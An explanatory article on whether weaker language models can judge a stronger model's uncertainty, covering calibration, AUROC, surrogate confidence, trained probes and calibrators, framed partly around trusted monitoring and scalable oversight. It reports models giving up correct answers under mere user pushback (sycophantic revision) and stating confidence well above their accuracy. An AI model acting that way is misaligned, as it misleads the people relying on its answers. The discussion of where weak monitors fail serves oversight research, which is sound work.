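# Can weaker models reliably judge when stronger models are uncertain?

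## What it means to judge another model's uncertainty

A large language model answers a question by producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over the possible next tokens. Companies and researchers increasingly use a second language model, the judge, to check the answers of the first, the answering model. The judge is often the less capable of the two, and the difference in their accuracy on the same tasks is called the capability gap.

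Developers accept weaker judges because a small model takes little enough compute to run on every answer, and because an older, simpler model can be easier to trust than a new one. The second reason is the premise of trusted monitoring, in which a trusted weaker model reviews the work of an untrusted stronger one. The strongest model in existence has no stronger judge, so research on scalable oversight studies how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

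### Being unsure and being wrong

"This answer is uncertain" can mean that the answering model is unsure, or that the answer is likely to be wrong. Being unsure is a fact about how the model behaves. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) define a model as more unsure of an answer the more likely it is to give a conflicting one if asked again. Whether the answer is wrong also depends on the world, so it cannot be determined from the model's own probabilities.

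People confuse a model's uncertainty with error because the two usually occur together. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The model gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.554 when it was right and 0.249 when it was wrong. A judge that only detected uncertainty would therefore catch many errors, but it would miss the ones the model made without doubt.

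Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted those. They ran five open models on 22,267 trivia questions, each model in two versions: the base version, fresh from its training on raw text, and the instruction-tuned version, which further training has turned into an assistant. They treated an answer as confident when the (geometric) mean probability of its tokens was at least 0.95. For Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, the four combinations came out like this:

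| Combination | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1,885 | 5,140 |
| Less confident and right | 8,318 | 3,308 |
| Less confident and wrong | 11,986 | 11,993 |
| Confident and wrong | 50 | 1,768 |

Low confidence in a right answer leads at most to an unnecessary check, and low confidence in a wrong answer helps catch the error. The last row, wrong answers given with high confidence, is the dangerous one, because any filter that lets confident answers through lets these through too. About 3% of the confident answers were wrong in the base version, compared with about 26% in the tuned version. These are small models, and a cutoff of 0.95 groups an answer at 0.94 with one at 0.30, so the exact shares may not carry over to the strongest systems. But such a filter would miss confident errors at any model size. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free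 Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) argues that a signal taken only from the answering model's own distribution can measure its confidence but cannot establish whether that confidence is deserved.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that a model can be confidently wrong even when it has learned the right answer. They selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, slightly changed the prompt, for instance by presenting the question as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers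 from wrong ones. A judge therefore cannot assume that an answer is right just because the model has learned the fact and sounds sure.

### Three failures a judge may look for

Overconfidence is the most familiar of the three. Confidence here is a number from 0 to 1 (or a percentage) meant as the probability that an answer is correct, and a model is overconfident when that number runs higher than the share of its answers that are correct. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave GPT-5.6-sol questions about a folder of financial documents. Over 123 answers its confidence averaged 98.5%, and the grader marked 82.9% of them right. (That grader also marked some correct answers wrong, so the true gap is probably smaller.)

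A model's overconfidence can vary with the task and with whether an answer is presented as its own. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested a model of the same name on telling real portraits from generated ones, and its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.1 points. Llama 4 Maverick was overconfident by 29 points on the same portraits. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence in some wrong answers was close to zero when the answers were presented as the user's, but as high as 60% when they were presented as the models' own.

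A hedging failure is a mismatch between a model's wording and its behaviour. Suppose a model is asked the same question ten times and gives five different dates, each stated without qualification, as in "The treaty dates from 1648". Its wording shows less doubt than its behaviour does. Adding "I might be mistaken" to an answer the model would repeat every time is also a hedging failure. If the model would give the same wrong answer on every attempt, stating it without qualification is a confident error but not a hedging failure, because the wording matches the behaviour.

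To judge another model's uncertainty, a judge has to assess how confident the answer sounds and find out how sure the answering model is, then compare the two. The first task is easier. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) had a judge model score how decisive a text sounds, from 0 to 1. On short answers, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model by current standards, correlated at 0.88 with human ratings.

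An unwarranted revision is a change of answer that no new evidence or argument justifies. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies Brendan Canty as a musician, then switches to "poet" when the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" It contrasts this with a warranted revision, in which a model first names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, then corrects itself after receiving a reference note that names Max Bruch.

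Counting how often a model changes its answer will mislead a judge of its uncertainty. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion in 21% of cases, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5's lower rate looks like firmness, but it was also far less likely to change its answer when a more credible source made the suggestion, even where changing would have corrected a mistake (27% against 98% for Sonnet 5).

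### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and gives 95% confidence for every answer. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If it were calibrated, 95% of the answers it gave at 95% confidence would be correct. A judge who knows the model's record can correct for this by reading every future 95% as 80%. The adjusted confidences would be calibrated, but they wouldn't help the judge tell which answers are wrong, because every answer would still have the same confidence.

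Finding the 20 wrong answers requires scores that differ between right and wrong answers, and two measures capture how well the scores separate them. AUROC compares each correct answer with each wrong one, which gives 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs in the example. It is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Every pair in the example ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. It would be 1 if every correct answer scored higher than every wrong one. Selective AUC, the main measure in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023), applies to a model that may decline to answer. The model's accuracy is measured on the 10% of questions with the highest confidence scores, then on the top 20%, and so on up to all of them, and the results are averaged. If every answer has the same confidence, the order is random, accuracy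 is 80% at every share, and the selective AUC is 0.80.

A second model also gets 80 answers right with an average confidence of 95%. It is 98% confident in 70 of its answers, of which 65 are right, and 88% confident in the other 30, of which 15 are right. This model is as overconfident as the first, but someone who rechecks its 30 less confident answers will find 15 of its 20 errors.

| Confidence attached to the 100 answers (80 right) | Overconfidence | AUROC | Selective AUC |
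|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on all | 15 points | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80% on all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 98% on 70 (65 right), 88% on 30 (15 right) | 15 points | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Selective AUC and AUROC are not interchangeable, because selective AUC rises with plain accuracy. If a model gets 95 of 100 answers right, scores that carry no information still give a selective AUC of about 0.95, but an AUROC of about 0.5.

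Models can also rank problems well in practice while being very badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. Its probabilities averaged 0.617 on the 87 valid problems, but it solved only nine, or 0.103. The AUROC was nonetheless 0.714, and four of the nine successes were among the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher. Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, but a mathematician deciding how to use computing time would still have done better with these probabilities than without them. Accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration either. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the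 best calibrated.

Yona and colleagues find that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them, and the loss became negligible only from about 0.95.

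Some signals score well below even 0.70. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) coded the hedges that five open models produced unprompted on factual questions. Three quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge, and the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that used terms with special definitions the model had not been given. Repeated samples and stated confidence both reached about 0.62. When the term was a common word with a new meaning, stated confidence dropped to 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

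### When errors are rare

A judge usually has to turn its score into a decision to flag an answer or let it pass. Take one that flags 60% of errors and 20% of correct answers. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, it flags 12 of them, along with 16 of the 80 correct answers, and 12 of 28 flags (43%) are right. Give the same judge a better answering model, with only 2 wrong answers in 100. It now flags on average 1.2 errors and 19.6 correct answers, and about 6% of its flags are right. In general, if p is the share of answers that are wrong, h the share of errors the judge flags and f the share of correct answers it flags, then

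share of flags that are right = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

The same judge has an AUROC of 0.70 both times. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that AUROC and related measures don't change with how often errors occur, but the share of flags that are correct does. Forgetting this is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests models as monitors, guards against it by reporting how many flags would be correct if 8% of cases were bad.

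*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports realistic error rates for models that check citations for fabricated or false details. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the bad citations but wrongly flagged 41.1% of the good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 47.6% of the bad ones but wrongly flagged just 5.0% of the good ones. If 2% of citations were bad, 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right, compared with about 16% of Gemini's. When errors are rare, avoiding false flags matters more than catching a large share of the errors.

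As answering models improve, they make fewer errors, so the flags of an unchanged weaker judge become less reliable even if it catches the same share of errors. The flags still help, though. When 2 in 100 answers are wrong, someone checking at random needs about 50 checks to find an error, while someone following the flags in the first example needs about 17. Such a judge can sort answers for review, but it shouldn't reject them on its own.

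### What the judge has to go on

Which failures a judge can detect depends on what it sees, and the experiments on weaker judges differ a great deal here.

A record of which earlier answers were correct exposes overconfidence. But someone must first establish the correct answers, which is hardest on tasks where the answering model is more capable than every available checker. A record from one task may also mislead on another, as the gap between the document questions and the portraits suggests.

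Repeated samples show whether the answering model wavers, so they are the natural evidence for a hedging failure, but they are weak evidence of truth. When Huang and colleagues sampled each confident error of the tuned models ten more times, 68.4% of the errors came back as the same false answer. Semantic entropy's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.78 on the base models to 0.51 on the tuned ones. Samples also cost money, since the answering model must write each one in full.

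The reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it answers. It gives the judge individual steps to check, and a judge may be able to spot a bad step in an argument it could not have produced. But the answering model wrote the reasoning too, and a judge that accepts it without checking will also accept its mistakes. To detect an unwarranted revision, the judge also needs to see the first answer, the second answer, and the conversation between them.

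A judge that sees only another model's answer can compare it with the answer it would have given. In Gorbett and Jana's method, the judge reads the finished answer in a single pass without generating any text. They estimate that methods that generate new text use ten to a hundred times as much compute.

A judge that sees only the question has the least information. It can estimate how hard the question is, but it can't take the particular answer into account. Shrivastava and colleagues nevertheless tried this, pairing GPT-4's answers with the confidence that a weaker model, Llama 2, had in its own answers to the same questions.

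## Borrowing a strong model's confidence from a weaker one

In November 2023, users could not see the token probabilities of the two strongest language models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1.3. To find out how confident GPT-4 was in an answer, they had to ask it for a number. Shrivastava and colleagues tried taking the number from Llama 2 instead, whose probabilities anyone could read because Meta had published its weights. The models in their experiment are long out of date, but Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) note in *Pinocchio* that token probabilities are increasingly hidden in recent models.

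### The 2023 experiment

GPT-4 answers a multiple-choice question, and a weaker model, called the surrogate, answers the same question without being shown GPT-4's answer. The probability the surrogate gives to its own choice is used as the confidence in GPT-4's answer, even if the two models choose different options. For example, if GPT-4 picks B and Llama 2 picks D with a probability of 0.8, GPT-4's B gets a confidence of 0.8. This makes sense if the surrogate's probability mainly reflects how easy the question is.

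A second version mixes the surrogate's probability with the confidence that GPT-4 states when asked:

C = (1 − α) × C_M + α × C_S

Here C_M is the main model's stated confidence, C_S is the surrogate's probability, and α is the surrogate's share, between 0 and 1.

Shrivastava and colleagues used 12 question-answering datasets: TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA, MedQA (medical licensing exams) and eight subjects from the MMLU benchmark, with up to 250 questions from each. They tested Llama 2, Anthropic's Claude-v1.3 and three OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the older text-davinci-003). They tried 24 prompts for getting the models to state their confidence, and the choice of prompt made little difference. GPT-4 answered 73.5% of the questions correctly on average and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 58.8%, a capability gap of about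 15 points.

| Source of the confidence | GPT-4, selective AUC | GPT-4, AUROC | Claude-v1.3, selective AUC | Claude-v1.3, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.805 | 0.65 | 0.735 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B alone | 0.821 | 0.66 | 0.763 | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence with 0.1% of Llama 2 | 0.830 | 0.69 | 0.764 | 0.68 |
| Best mixture | 0.834 | 0.70 | 0.772 | 0.69 |

The selective AUC makes the surrogate look better than it is, because even random scores would have given GPT-4 a selective AUC of 0.735, its plain accuracy. Replacing GPT-4's own reported confidence with the surrogate's raised the AUROC only from 0.65 to 0.66. It is surprising that a weaker model, looking only at the question, did as well as GPT-4 itself. But GPT-4's reported confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were right, so matching it doesn't make the weaker model a reliable judge.

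The mixture is an improvement, but only enough to help someone decide which answers to recheck first. At about the same AUROC, the model Yona and colleagues simulated had to withhold half of its correct answers to reach a 5% error rate.

The borrowed numbers were also badly calibrated. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy. For GPT-4 it was 0.164 with stated confidence, 0.242 with Llama 2's probabilities and 0.123 with the mixture. Llama 2's probabilities reflect its own chances of being right, which are lower than GPT-4's. On OpenbookQA, GPT-4 got 94% of the answers right and the borrowed confidences were off by 37 points on average, so they must have been too low. Before using Llama 2's probabilities to find out whether GPT-4 is overconfident, a user would have to rescale them against a record of GPT-4's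 results.

### Why a share of 0.1% helps

GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight different values across all 12 datasets. Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 different values. Suppose GPT-4 states 0.9 for two answers, and Llama 2's probabilities on the two questions are 0.85 and 0.35. With α at 0.001, the combined scores are 0.89995 and 0.89945. This tiny difference breaks the tie, which is enough to affect ranking measures because they use only the order. An answer for which GPT-4 states 0.8 stays below both of them whatever Llama 2's probability is.

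This tie-breaking achieved 86% of the best mixture's gain in selective AUC and needs no tuning. The best mixture gave GPT-4 a weight of 0.4 and Claude a weight of 0.6. Shrivastava and colleagues found these weights by comparing average results across the datasets, which may slightly overstate the mixture's gain.

So most of the benefit came from ordering answers that GPT-4's coarse numbers had left tied. Some of that order may already have been present in GPT-4's hidden probabilities. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) provides evidence for this from a different model, Qwen3-32B, which was used to check the actions of AI agents. The paper compares the confidence the model stated, from 0 to 100, with the probability it gave to its one-word verdict on the same action. The probability had the higher AUROC on five of six datasets, by 0.09 to 0.18. Both measures came from the same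 model, so a difference in ability can't explain the gap.

A finer confidence signal from GPT-4 itself helped. Sampling GPT-4's answer and confidence five times and combining the results gave an AUROC of 0.72 without a surrogate. Mixing in Llama 2 as the surrogate raised this to 0.74, a smaller gain than it gave when GPT-4 stated its confidence only once.

### Shared difficulty

Shrivastava and colleagues argue that the transfer works because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. A model spreads its probability over more options when a question is hard, so Llama 2's probabilities can reflect a question's difficulty even when it can't answer correctly. To support this, they measured the correlation between pairs of models in which questions they got right. The correlation with GPT-4 was 0.39 for Llama 2 70B and 0.19 for the smaller Llama 2 13B, which got 47.2%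 of the questions right.

Given the models' average accuracies, a correlation of 0.39 implies that Llama 2 70B failed roughly 73% of the questions GPT-4 got wrong and 30% of those GPT-4 got right. For the 13B model, the figures are about 69% and 47%. The smaller model failed nearly as many of the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but it also failed so many of the others that its failure on a question is little evidence that GPT-4 failed too.

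Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, giving eight open models 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics. They defined a problem's difficulty for one model as the share of the other seven that failed it. When they split the models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on one set and 0.52 on the other. Difficulty is therefore partly shared across models, but how much depends on the problems.

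How well one model's uncertainty tracked the failures of the others depended on the measure. The average entropy of its tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, correlated with their failures at only about 0.25. A better measure was how often its answer changed over seven rewordings of the same problem, at 0.53 to 0.56. That measure still worked on problems the model itself had solved (0.42 and 0.55), as the shared-difficulty account predicts. It also costs seven extra answers per problem, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues needed only one probability from Llama 2. (The probability of a multiple-choice option is not the same as average entropy over a long solution, so the figure of 0.25 doesn't carry over directly.)

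### A widening capability gap

If the method works because the same questions are hard for both models, the signal should weaken as the answering model becomes more accurate relative to the surrogate. The 2023 results mostly fit this prediction. Llama 2 70B's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.74 on its own answers and 0.71 on those of GPT-3.5, which was about equally accurate. The AUROC was 0.67 on answers from Claude-v1.3, which was 7 points more accurate, and 0.66 on those from GPT-4.

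The pattern is sharper in the individual datasets, where the surrogate generally did worse as the accuracy gap between the models widened. Over all 12 datasets, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the surrogate's AUROC is about −0.75. On US foreign policy, the two models were equally accurate and the surrogate's AUROC for GPT-4 was 0.76. The gap was widest on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4 got 84% right and Llama 2 got 52%. The surrogate's AUROC there was about 0.54, well below the 0.67 of GPT-4's own stated confidence. Llama 2's probabilities did separate its *own* right and wrong answers to the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.75, but that information didn't transfer to GPT-4. Single datasets are noisy (GPT-4 made only about 41 errors on TruthfulQA), and the surrogate still reached 0.65 on conceptual physics despite a gap of 23 points.

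A weaker surrogate's probabilities may also be a poor guide to whether its own answers are right. Sychev, Goncharov and Vyazhev (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, compared Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the largest models, right answers had clearly lower entropy than wrong ones, but in the smallest, the entropies of right and wrong answers overlapped. A smaller surrogate can still provide much of the benefit, though. When Shrivastava and colleagues mixed Llama 2 13B's probabilities with GPT-4's stated confidence, they kept 66% of the gain in selective AUC that the 70B model had given.

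Hayes and colleagues tested a far wider gap between models. They drew five answers per question from Qwen3-VL-8B, measured how much the answers varied, and used the result as the confidence in answers from much stronger models, including GPT-5.2. On 1,376 answers to hard questions, the kind for which people most need a strong model, the AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing. The gap may not be the only cause. When they applied similar sampling measures to Llama-3.1-8B's *own* answers, the measures were also near chance on hard tasks, although they worked on easy ones. The variation in a small model's answers may carry little information when nearly every question is hard for it.

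### Errors only the strong model makes

Even a surrogate with excellent probabilities would miss errors on questions that are hard only for the stronger model. By the estimate above, about 27% of GPT-4's errors in 2023 fell on questions that Llama 2 70B got right. Llama 2 may have been unsure on some of these questions, and its low confidence could still have flagged GPT-4's errors there.

In a more recent case, Bao and colleagues sorted 200 problems by difficulty and compared GPT-5.4 with two weaker models, from the Gemma and Phi families. On the 95 easiest problems, the weaker models got everything right, while GPT-5.4 got 93.7%, making six of its 42 total errors. A confidence score based on how hard the weaker models find a problem would probably rank those six answers among the safest. Six is a small number, but if a stronger model fixes most of the errors it shares with weaker models,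 errors like these will make up a larger proportion of those that remain.

Improving the surrogate also can't fix the fact that its confidence score ignores the strong model's answer. Llama 2's score for a question is the same whether GPT-4 answers B or C, and the same for Claude's answer. As Hayes and colleagues point out, such a score is identical for every answer to a given question, so its AUROC among those answers is exactly 0.5. For the same reason, the score doesn't change if GPT-4 abandons a right answer under pressure from the user, so it can't detect an unwarranted revision. It can't detect a hedging failure either, because that would require reading the answer's wording.

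### What later work kept and changed

*A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2023) listed surrogate models as a way to apply probability-based methods to closed models. Researchers have since extended the idea in several ways.

Estimating a model's overall accuracy is less demanding than judging single answers. Active testing estimates accuracy with few labels by choosing the test questions most worth labelling. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) found that a surrogate model with 7 billion parameters could guide this choice for a model ten times its size, and that older Llama models could guide it for the newer Gemma-3. The surrogate only needs to estimate roughly which questions are hard, because the labels are used to determine whether the answers are correct.

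Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, try to make the surrogate more like the closed model it stands in for. They first train the surrogate to imitate the closed model's answers until a second network can no longer distinguish the two. They then run the closed model's answer through the surrogate and compute an uncertainty from the surrogate's raw output scores. With a surrogate as small as 1% of the closed model's size, the method improved AUROC by 18.2% on average over the strongest alternatives that also lacked access to the closed model's internals. *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* examines another approach, which trains a small predictor on the stronger model's record of right and wrong answers.

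Zhao and colleagues skip the training and instead have the surrogate, an open model, score actions that an agent proposes, such as a database query or a refund. The model reads the user's request together with the action. One score is the probability it gives to the values the agent filled in. A variant subtracts the log-probability the same values would have had without the request, because a common default value looks likely whatever the user asked for. A third score is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the action is correct.

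The average gain over the agent's stated confidence was again small, at 0.022 AUROC for the yes-or-no score across five datasets. The gain was much larger on hard programming problems, where the score reached 0.825 compared with 0.598 for stated confidence, but the judge in that test was a large open model. A more capable judge helped with some scores and not others. A 14-billion-parameter model matched a 32-billion-parameter one when the score was the plain probability of the agent's values, but the larger model did significantly better on the yes-or-no question in six of nine comparisons.

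Reading the action removes the limit of one score per question, but the scores can still be uninformative or misleading. The yes-or-no score was at chance (0.52) on calls where the user had left out a required detail, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the method catches errors that depend on facts outside the context. In some tasks the plain probability was higher for wrong calls than for correct ones, because the open model assigned a higher probability to a generic wrong call than to a correct but unusual one. An operator therefore needs labelled examples from the same kind of task to know whether a high score suggests a correct call or a wrong one.

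## Training a small model to predict when a larger one is right

Borrowed confidence measures which questions are hard for the weaker model. A developer who has a record of the stronger model's right and wrong answers can instead train the weaker model to predict which questions are hard for the stronger one. In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a way of doing this that takes very little compute. It worked well on trivia, less well on exam questions, and poorly when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

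### A probe that sees only the question

The stronger model first answers a set of questions with known solutions, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong. A smaller open model then reads each question without answering it. While reading, it computes an embedding, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that represents the text. The researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the mark from the embedding. The simplest kind of probe, logistic regression, has one weight for each number in the embedding:

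P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the embedding, w is the list of weights, w · h is the sum of each number in h times its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that questions the stronger model got right tend to score high and those it got wrong tend to score low. Scoring a new question then takes one pass through the small model, before the stronger model has written anything.

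The probe can work even if the small model can't answer any of the questions. The small model may be unable to name the composer of an obscure opera but still represent the opera as obscure, which is all the probe needs. This removes one weakness of surrogate confidence, which became less useful as the capability gap between the models widened. But like surrogate confidence, the probe's score doesn't depend on the larger model's answer.

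Zhu and colleagues tested fifteen open models as predictors of when two answering models were right, using six benchmarks. With embeddings from Llama3-8b, the AUROC was 0.834 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU. Yona and colleagues' simulation suggests that the TriviaQA score could be useful for filtering answers, but that the MMLU score is only good for deciding which to recheck first. The MMLU score is no better than the one Llama 2's probabilities achieved on GPT-4's answers without any training, although the models and questions differ. In the best case, answering only the questions that the predictor scored higher raised the answering model's accuracy by 17.9%.

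Larger predictors were not reliably better. Results depended more on how well the small model's embeddings fit the stronger model's pattern of right and wrong answers, which Zhu and colleagues call representational compatibility. A probe like the one above can only divide the embeddings with a flat boundary. If the questions the stronger model fails are scattered among those it gets right, the probe can't separate them, however much the small model knows. A developer should therefore test several small models on labelled examples rather than just take the largest.

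The signal was weaker on benchmarks that require a lot of reasoning, such as SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. This is probably because success in a long derivation depends on steps that the question doesn't show, while the difficulty of a trivia question is mostly clear from the question itself.

Probes trained on one dataset also did poorly on others. A probe trained on trivia may have learned to give low scores to obscure names, which is little help with organic chemistry. It will still score every chemistry question, and the user can't tell from a score that the question is unlike those the probe was trained on. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these probes are best used on the kind of question they were trained on. Their earlier workshop paper, *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), reached a more optimistic conclusion, that smaller models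 could predict a frontier model's factual correctness "with high accuracy".

### Asking a small model without training it

Instead of using a probe, a developer could ask the small model for a prediction. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven open models of 0.9 to 120 billion parameters. Before answering a question, each model predicted whether a judge model would grade its answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The five datasets covered medical diagnosis, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and undergraduate exams. Because the models predicted their own grades and not those of a stronger model, the study is only indirect evidence about weaker judges. The smaller models' predictions were typically no better than random guessing, and sometimes worse. Larger models did better, especially those trained to reason at length.

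Ashley and colleagues then tried two remedies. They gave each model a report card listing its most common grade on each dataset, which helped many of the small models a great deal. They also fine-tuned four small models on records of their grades. This raised prediction accuracy by an average of 52 percentage points for Llama 3.2 1B, 24 for Llama 3.2 3B and 7 for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it slightly for MobileLLM 0.9B.

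These gains don't show that the models learned to tell their good answers from their bad ones. The report card has only one grade per dataset, so a model can benefit from it just by recognising the type of question and repeating the grade. Fine-tuning also worked best for models whose answers mostly got the same grade. If 90% of a model's answers to competition problems are "bad", it can predict its grades with 90% accuracy by always predicting "bad".

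*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides better evidence that small models contain information that prompting doesn't elicit. It compares two ways of using small models to evaluate answers, prompting them and training classifiers on their internal representations. The classifiers did much better on mathematics and science benchmarks, even with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and in many cases came close to full-size judge models.

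### Reading the answer as well

Hayes and colleagues trained a small model, which they call a calibrator, to read the answer along with the question. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, the open model whose repeated samples had been useless as a surrogate. They fine-tuned it on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, to questions from 20 benchmarks. Hayes and colleagues prioritized benchmarks where strong models score between 20% and 80%, because these models make few errors on many older benchmarks. The calibrator receives the question, the first 800 characters of the answer, and the names of the benchmark and the answering model. It outputs one of two tokens, meaning "right" or "wrong", and the probability of the "right" token is the confidence.

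| Source of the confidence | AUROC on 1,953 held-out answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, asked to judge the answer without training | 0.532 |
| Length of the answer | 0.566 |
| The answering model's stated confidence | 0.610 |
| Stated confidence and length combined | 0.649 |
| Calibrator, question left blank | 0.805 |
| Calibrator, without the names of benchmark and model | 0.813 |
| Calibrator, full input | 0.863 |

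As with the probes, the size of the predictor mattered little. A calibrator with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion. Adding training data helped much more, although 2,000 examples were enough to reach 91% of the full performance.

Part of the 0.863 AUROC comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. The answering models got 88% right on MMMU, which has college-level questions with images, and 17% on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. A calibrator that knew only these averages would correctly rank most pairs made up of one answer from each benchmark. Within single benchmarks, the AUROC averaged 0.793, ranging from 0.958 on LiveBench, which mixes mathematics, coding and reasoning, to 0.557 on the Humanity's Last Exam questions with images.

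To test whether the calibrator uses more than the question's difficulty, Hayes and colleagues took the 397 test questions that at least one of the seven models got right and at least one got wrong. Among the answers to a single one of these questions, the calibrator's AUROC averaged 0.726, where a score based only on the question would get 0.5. The calibrator could have reached 0.726 by giving higher scores to answers labelled with the names of stronger models, which are right more often. The researchers therefore swapped answers between models while leaving the names in place, and the AUROC was still 0.705.

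It is less clear which features of the answer the calibrator uses. Its AUROC was still 0.805 when it couldn't see the question, although a long answer often reveals the question. Adding or deleting hedges such as "maybe" changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. The calibrator also couldn't find the mistake within an answer, with an AUROC of 0.53 on individual reasoning steps. It may mostly have learned what wrong answers tend to look like, without checking whether an answer is true. Its failures fit this explanation. It gave a confidence above 0.9 to 48 wrong answers, many of which were well written but didn't match the picture. On Humanity's Last Exam, it gave at least half of the rare correct answers a confidence below 0.2.

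The small model's predictions have a limited practical benefit. The answering models got only about half of these deliberately hard questions right. Depending on the answering model, an operator could accept 27% to 35% of the answers without review, and 90% of those would be correct. To reach 95% overall accuracy, reviewers would still have to check about 79% of the answers.

The calibrator worked better on new models than the probes did on new datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 on thirteen models it was not trained on, including 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the calibrator was trained. It seems to have generalized because it was trained on the records of several models, as Generalized Correctness Models also are. The records of less capable models were especially useful. When the training data included only the four strongest models, the average on eleven unseen models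 was 0.649. Several of those eleven, such as Mistral-7B, are weak, so the calibrator may have needed examples of the mistakes that weak models make.

When Hayes and colleagues left five of the 20 benchmarks out of training, the calibrator's AUROC was almost the same on those five as on the others (0.875 and 0.877). But closely related benchmarks often stayed in the training data; the calibrator that had not seen MathVerse, for example, had seen MathVista and MathVision. When they left out whole domains, the AUROC fell and the confidences were off by 27 points on average. Rescaling the confidences with about 100 labelled answers from the new domain reduced the average error to 5 points but did not restore the AUROC.

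### Groups the judge can recognise

Rescaling with a hundred labels corrects only the average for a whole kind of answer. A finer correction requires smaller groups of answers, and the judge must be able to tell which group an answer belongs to. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) formalized this idea as a condition called multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned with fairness in decisions such as lending, where a predictor might give everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan, including those who would repay it.

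The condition starts from a collection of groups, which may overlap, such as "questions about law" and "questions with a numerical answer". A predictor is multicalibrated for that collection if it is calibrated within every group. That is, for every group S and every confidence v,

| (share of right answers among members of S with confidence v) − v | ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. (The full definition makes an allowance for very small sets.)

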